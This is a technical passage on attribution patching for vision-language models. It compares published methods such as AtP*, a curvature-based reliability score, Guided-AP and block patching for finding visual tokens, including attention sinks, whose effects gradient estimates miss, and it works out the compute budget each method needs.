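If 44,800 patched runs are too many to run, an experimenter can use the gradient to choose which visual tokens to patch exactly, but may then never check a token whose effect the gradient underestimates. Three published procedures are meant to reduce this risk, though their developers tested them only on language models and mostly on attention heads and neurons.

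### Patching the top of the list, then sampling the rest

AtP*, a method from Kramár and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate each component's effect, with corrections for saturated attention and cancellation. The experimenter then ranks the components by the absolute value of these estimates and patches them exactly, starting from the top. After this step, it is still unknown how large an effect any of the unpatched components could have.

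To find out, Kramár and colleagues patch random subsets of the remaining components. Each component enters a subset with probability p, independently of the others, and one run measures the effect of the whole subset. For component i,

apparent effect = (average effect of subsets that contain i) − (average effect of subsets that don't).

The same runs give an apparent effect for every component. If effects are additive, the other components contribute about equally to both averages, so the difference between the averages estimates the true effect of i.

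To get a bound, they pick an effect size θ and test the hypothesis that the component's true effect is at least θ, using

t = (θ − |apparent effect|) / standard error.

Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of subsets to have different variances, turns t into a p-value. The method uses the largest p-value among the remaining components, which belongs to the component for which a large effect is hardest to rule out. The smallest θ that can be rejected at the 5% level is a 95% upper bound on any missed effect. On a single prompt pair with one large missed effect, the method detected it fairly early. On a set of prompt pairs with no large missed effect, the bound kept falling as the sample grew.

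Patching subsets is far more efficient than patching a random sample of single tokens. Suppose 1,520 visual tokens remain. One is a missed sink with an effect of 4, and the others have effects spread evenly between 0 and 0.02. If effects add up exactly, the standard error is about

√(sum of the other tokens' squared effects / number of subsets),

whatever the value of p. After 64 subsets, the sink's apparent effect is 4 with a standard error of 0.06. The other tokens have a standard error of 0.5, because the sink is in some of their subsets by chance, but 4 still stands out clearly. If the experimenter then repeats the test without the sink, the 95% bound falls to about 0.3. Patching 64 of the 1,520 tokens one at a time would have found the sink with a probability of only 4%.

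The weak point is the assumption that effects add up. Kramár and colleagues show that if components interact in pairs, a component's apparent effect is biased by p times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With p = 0.5, each run replaces half of the remaining image tokens, so a red car becomes a mixture of red and blue tokens. Replacing these tokens may also create a massive activation or move one to another token.

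Smaller subsets reduce the bias. With p = 0.05, a subset has about 76 tokens and the bias is a tenth as large. There is still a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 subsets contains the sink. However, each token is in only about three subsets, which is too few for a reliable t-test. The test also assumes roughly normal data, and a single sink makes the data heavily skewed. Kramár and colleagues suggest that a bootstrap may be more reliable, though it requires more computation.

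### A reliability score from the curvature

Zhang and Wang try to predict which estimates are wrong before anyone runs an exact patch. Their procedure, Screen–Flag–Fix, computes the gradient estimate for every component and then a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |estimate|).

R is the size of the second-order correction relative to the estimate. The leading error is a small fraction of the estimate when R is close to 0, but may be as large as the estimate when R is about 1. Zhang and Wang treat R as infinite when the estimate is zero. They apply the second-order correction only to components whose R exceeds a threshold.

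They tested the score on 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, where its rank correlation with the actual relative error was 0.48. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of the components. These included 89% of the components with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large. These figures imply that about 16% of all components had such errors, so a flagged component was roughly twice as likely as a random one to be badly estimated. If the threshold flagged visual tokens at the same rate, an experimenter would have to check 640 out of 1,600.

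The score is also a poor guide to which flagged components to check first. Its AUC, the probability that a badly estimated component scores higher than a well-estimated one, was 0.70. It would have been at least about 0.75 if the score had ordered the flagged components no worse than chance. The highest scores were therefore less reliable warnings than the moderately high ones, possibly because dividing by a tiny estimate inflates the score.

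The results look much better for longer patches. Zhang and Wang split the components into quartiles by the length of the patch difference and, separately, by the size of the true effect. In both cases, the AUC exceeded 0.97 in the upper three quartiles for every model they evaluated. The low overall figure must therefore come from the lowest quartile or from comparisons between quartiles. This is encouraging for high-norm tokens, but the longest quartile of 1,600 tokens would contain 400, so a handful of sinks would hardly affect its AUC.

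The score also works on most of the earlier toy cases. R is 0.99 for the patch from (100, 1) to (1, 1), 25 for the reverse patch, and 2.9 for a sink whose attention falls from 99% to 20%. For the harmless patch from (100, 1) to (100, 3), it is 0.0003. The threshold of 0.3 therefore separates the bad estimates from the good one, but the correction doesn't help with the bad ones. When a long patch has a high score, it is better to patch it exactly than to apply the correction.

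The score fails when a sink has exactly half of the attention, because the sigmoid has no curvature there and R is 0. If the patch raises the sink's attention logit by 6, the weight rises by 0.50, but the estimated rise is 1.5. An exact patch would at least expose this error, because the estimate is too large.

Small estimates are a bigger problem for visual tokens. A background token with no real effect also has a tiny estimate, so R is the ratio of two tiny numbers and will often be large. The flagged list may contain the missed sink along with hundreds of irrelevant tokens. Ranking by the absolute size of the correction wouldn't separate the sink from the others, since the correction for the patch from (100, 1) to (1, 1) is only 0.0098.

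Zhang and Wang also prove a bound on the error left after they correct the flagged components. One term in the bound grows with the cube of the patch difference's length, so a difference 20 times the usual length can add 8,000 times as much to the bound. This makes the guarantee nearly useless for a token whose norm changes that much.

### What the score costs

On the name task in GPT-2, correcting only the components with R of at least 0.1 achieved 97% of the improvement from correcting all of them, with 28% of the computation. The 28% appears to leave out the computation of R itself. Computing R for a component requires δᵀHδ, and half of δᵀHδ is the one-step correction, so an experimenter who has computed R already has that correction. Flagging components by R therefore saves computation only if the next step requires more computation than the one-step correction, such as a correction in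 several steps.

The share of the gain that screening keeps also depends on the threshold and the measure. With a threshold of 0.3, Zhang and Wang flagged 7% of the components in Pythia-410M, 15% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only these lowered the median error by 10%, 24% and 30%, compared with 72% to 90% when they corrected every attention head. A median hardly moves when few components change, so it is a poor guide to how much the correction helps the most important ones.

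For visual tokens, the cost of the score may rule it out. To leave out interactions between tokens, it needs a separate Hessian-vector product, the operation that yields Hδ, for every token. Zhang and colleagues timed one such product at about 15 exact patches of attention heads in Qwen3-8B. At that rate, scoring 1,600 tokens individually would take as long as 24,000 exact patches, when patching every token takes only 1,600. (They ran the exact patches in batches of 16 and the products one at a time, so the ratio could be smaller with better code.)

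### One correction from 64 exact patches

Guided-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact patches to learn about the tokens or components it doesn't patch. Within a single prompt, the method has a budget of 256 exact patches per layer:

1. Sort the layer's neurons by absolute estimate into eight equal groups and patch eight random neurons from each group.
2. Compute the error of each of these 64 estimates and take the median.
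3. Spend the other 192 patches on the largest remaining estimates.
4. Add the median error to every estimate that has no exact result.

In Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, Guided-AP lowered the mean absolute error by 17% on the name task, 26% on factual completion and 20% on subject–verb agreement, compared with a baseline that used the same running time to patch the largest estimates exactly and made no corrections. Guided-AP did better than the baseline on at least 96 of the 100 prompts in each task. In Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, it lowered the error by 11% to 24%.

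These improvements reduced errors that were already small. On 30 prompts per task, plain attribution patching had a total error of 1.4% to 1.8% of the total effect, and Guided-AP cut this to 0.7% to 1.2%. By comparison, the median error for whole residual-stream vectors in GPT-2 and Pythia-410M was above 40%. Guided-AP and its baseline both recovered the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the correction mainly helped neurons outside the top ten.

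The sample needs to be random. When Zhang and colleagues computed the median error from the top-ranked components instead, the shift raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task, nearly doubling it on the name task in Gemma. Using the mean of the 64 randomly sampled errors instead of their median reduced the improvement on that task from 17% to 5%. A sample of 32 worked about as well as one of 64.

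Zhang and colleagues express the gain as a sum:

gain = benefit of the best common shift − loss from estimating that shift − errors that the displaced exact patches would have removed.

All of this assumes that most of the unpatched errors are similar, but a missed sink has a much larger error. Suppose its true effect is 4, its estimate is 0.01 and the median error is 0.005. Guided-AP would revise the estimate to 0.015. It adds the same amount to every unpatched token's estimate, so the sink keeps its place in their order from most negative to most positive. The median was chosen because a few large errors barely affect it, so the sink's error barely affects the correction.

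Ranking by estimate also misses the sink, because its estimate is close to zero. Only the random sample could still include it, and a sample of 64 of the 1,600 tokens would contain a particular sink 4% of the time. If most visual tokens have no measurable effect, the median error may be zero, in which case the shift changes nothing.

### Do the errors recur from image to image?

Guided-AP has a second version for analyses of many prompts. Zhang and colleagues made 1,600 exact measurements of attention heads on 50 prompts and computed the average error of the estimates for each head measured. They then added these average errors to the heads' average estimates on 100 new prompts, without running any exact patches on those prompts.

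On factual completion, this correction lowered the error of the average effects by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, relative to the uncorrected averages. The measurements covered only 13% and 18% of the heads, so a few recurring errors must have made up most of the total. However, the correction raised the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and it had no established benefit on subject–verb agreement.

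Adding an average error to an estimate makes it more accurate only if the average has the right sign and is less than twice the size of the estimate's own error. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads on the prompts where the estimates were largest, and the errors there may differ from those on other prompts. They consider this selection a likely reason for the failure.

The initial measurements are also worthwhile only when an analysis covers many prompts. With the same amount of compute, using only exact patches was better in all twelve settings for an analysis of 100 prompts, and in ten of them for 1,000 prompts. Where the correction helped, it took about 500 to 2,700 prompts to make up for the compute used by the initial measurements.

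There is little reason to expect an average error for visual position 700 to help with the next image, because the content at that position changes from image to image, whereas an attention head is the same component in every prompt.

Errors are more likely to recur across many questions about one pair of images. If the question comes after the image in the prompt, the patch differences and the visual sinks that Kang and colleagues describe stay the same for every question. The gradient still changes with the question, so the errors may not recur, but this would be a reasonable place to test whether they do. Running hundreds of questions on one image pair would be unusual, though.

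To learn from other images, an experimenter could group tokens by type instead of position, such as tokens that are sinks only in the base run or only in the other run. Errors within a group may well be similar in size, but they probably won't all have the same sign. For a token that is long only in the base run, the estimate is close to zero, so the error is close to the true effect, which can be positive in one image and negative in the next.

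Zhang and colleagues draw the same distinction for attention heads. Choosing which components to patch requires knowing only the typical size of their errors, but correcting an estimate without patching also requires knowing the sign. Experience with recurring sinks could therefore help identify which visual tokens need an exact patch, but probably not how to correct their estimates without one.

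### A budget for one layer of 1,600 tokens

The following illustrative procedure combines parts of the published methods. Its thresholds are chosen for convenience, and nobody appears to have tested the combination.

1. Run both images, save the activations at the chosen layer, and compute the gradient in the base run.
2. Flag each visual token that has, in either run, a norm above ten times the layer's median or a massive activation in a known sink coordinate. Also flag each token whose norm at least doubles or halves between the runs.
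3. Patch every flagged token exactly, whatever its estimate.
4. Patch the tokens with the largest absolute estimates among the rest.
5. Patch a random sample of the tokens that remain.

Checking 16 flagged tokens, 64 top-ranked tokens and 64 sampled tokens takes 144 patched runs, or 9% of the 1,600 needed for the whole layer. At five runs a second, that is about half a minute instead of more than five minutes. All 28 layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B would take 4,032 runs, or 13 minutes instead of two and a half hours, and would need only one set of gradients.

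The number of flagged tokens will vary a lot between models. For example, the looser sink-coordinate rule selects every visual token in several Qwen models, so the experimenter needs the stricter rule for those models. Some attention sinks have ordinary norms, and finding them requires a further test, such as checking the direction of the token's key.

Flagging a token that is long only in the other run usually adds nothing, because its estimate tends to be much too large and would put it in the top 64 anyway. The flags matter most for tokens that are long only in the base run, because their estimates are close to zero. A second backward pass, through the other run, might also catch these tokens. The experimenter would rank each token by the larger of its two absolute estimates and still patch it in the original direction. For the patch from (100, 1) to (1, 1), the absolute estimates are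 0.0099 and 35, so the token would move to the top of the list. The second pass wouldn't help with a sink whose attention rises from 1% to 99%, because both estimates are far too small.

The sample shows whether the flags and the ranking have missed many important tokens. The experimenter should decide beforehand what counts as a large effect, for example more than half the largest effect found in steps 3 and 4. If even one of the 64 sampled tokens exceeds that threshold, the best estimate is that about 24 of the 1,520 do, and patching the whole layer makes sense.

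Finding no large effects in the sample is much weaker evidence of their absence than it may seem. The table shows how many could still exist among the 1,520 tokens at 95% confidence.

| Tokens sampled | Large effects that could remain | Runs for the layer, including the other 80 |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 68 | 144 |
| 256 | 16 | 336 |
| 760 | 4 | 840 |
| 1,444 | 0 | 1,524 |

With 64 sampled tokens, the bound still allows about 70 large effects. Ruling out even one would require sampling 95% of the tokens, which leaves little reason to screen. A random sample can therefore show that the screen isn't missing many large effects, but it can't show that the screen has caught a single important sink.

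### Covering every token with blocks

Kramár and colleagues doubt that the gradient is good enough for components as large as whole layers, and suggest exact patching for these. If this would take too many runs, as it may when patching every token at every layer of a long prompt, they recommend the Blocks method for a single prompt pair. Blocks randomly divides the components into blocks, patches each block, and then patches the individual components in the blocks with the largest effects.

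Dividing the 1,520 remaining tokens into 64 blocks gives about 24 tokens per block. The 64 runs then cover every token, whereas a sample of 64 covers only 4%. If a missed sink has an effect of 4 and the others have effects between 0 and 0.02, its block has an effect of about 4.2 and the other blocks about 0.24. Patching the tokens of that block takes at most 24 more runs. In total, the procedure would take 208 runs for the layer before opening any block, or 13% of a full sweep. (A hierarchical version opens a block by splitting it into smaller blocks, which saves runs if few tokens matter.)

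For this search, random blocks are better than squares of neighbouring tokens. A car that covers 50 tokens would contribute fewer than one token to the average block, so no block would stand out merely because it contained most of a car. The flagged tokens should keep their base-run activations throughout, because the experimenter has already measured those tokens.

Testing blocks relies on effects adding up, as testing random subsets does, but a block of 24 tokens disturbs the image much less than a subset of 760. Two large effects with opposite signs can still cancel if they land in the same block. Repeating the search with a new random division makes this unlikely to happen twice, since any two tokens share a block with a probability of about 1 in 64. The repeat also helps identify the sink. A token in a high-effect block both times is a strong candidate, because a block from one division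 shares fewer than one token, on average, with a block from the other.

The single-token sample is still useful because it measures the typical error of the estimates, which a block can't. If most errors in the sample have the same sign, the experimenter can also apply Guided-AP's median shift to the unpatched ordinary tokens. That would improve a heat map of the whole image but wouldn't help find a sink.

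### Comparing procedures at equal cost

A screening procedure that uses 144 exact patches should beat the gradient alone, because it replaces 144 estimates with exact results. The proper baseline, which Zhang and colleagues call "verify-more", uses the same computation to patch the 144 tokens with the largest estimates. Kramár and colleagues make a similar comparison by counting the runs needed to find the most important components, including the computation used for the estimates.

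The verify-more baseline can be hard to beat. The illustrative procedure uses 80 of its 144 patches on flagged or sampled tokens, while verify-more would use those 80 on tokens ranked roughly 65th to 144th. If an image has no missed sinks, verify-more will probably give better results. If one important sink has an estimate near zero, only checking the flagged tokens has a good chance of finding it. The comparison therefore depends on how often such sinks occur, and a test on a model without massive visual activations would favour verify-more.

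Comparing methods requires measuring their running time as well as counting their operations. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues applied a five-step second-order correction to 256 neurons per layer on the name task. This took 169 seconds, while patching all 14,336 neurons exactly took 125 seconds. The corrected estimates were also slightly less accurate than those from verify-more, which took less than 3 seconds.

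The better method can also depend on the accuracy required. To bring total error below 1% of the total effect on the name task, verify-more needed 2,416 exact patches and took 7.9 times as long as Guided-AP. On subject–verb agreement, verify-more needed 32 patches and was about three times as fast as Guided-AP. On factual completion, verify-more met the 1% target after 5,664 patches, but Guided-AP never met it with its fixed budget.

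For visual tokens, a fair test would give every procedure the same 144 runs and include at least four other procedures: verify-more, a purely random choice of tokens, the tokens with the longest patch differences, and the flagged tokens plus the 128 tokens with the largest estimates. The last would show whether the random sample justifies the runs it uses. The results should include the largest effect each procedure missed in each image, because a method like Guided-AP can lower the average error without finding any more sinks.

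This test requires the exact effect of every token. For 100 image pairs and three layers, that takes 480,000 patched runs, or about 27 hours at five runs a second. With those results saved, the experimenter can replay, without running the model again, any procedure that patches tokens one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did to compare different samples. Only the subsets and blocks require new runs, because the effect of patching several tokens together can't be calculated from their individual effects.
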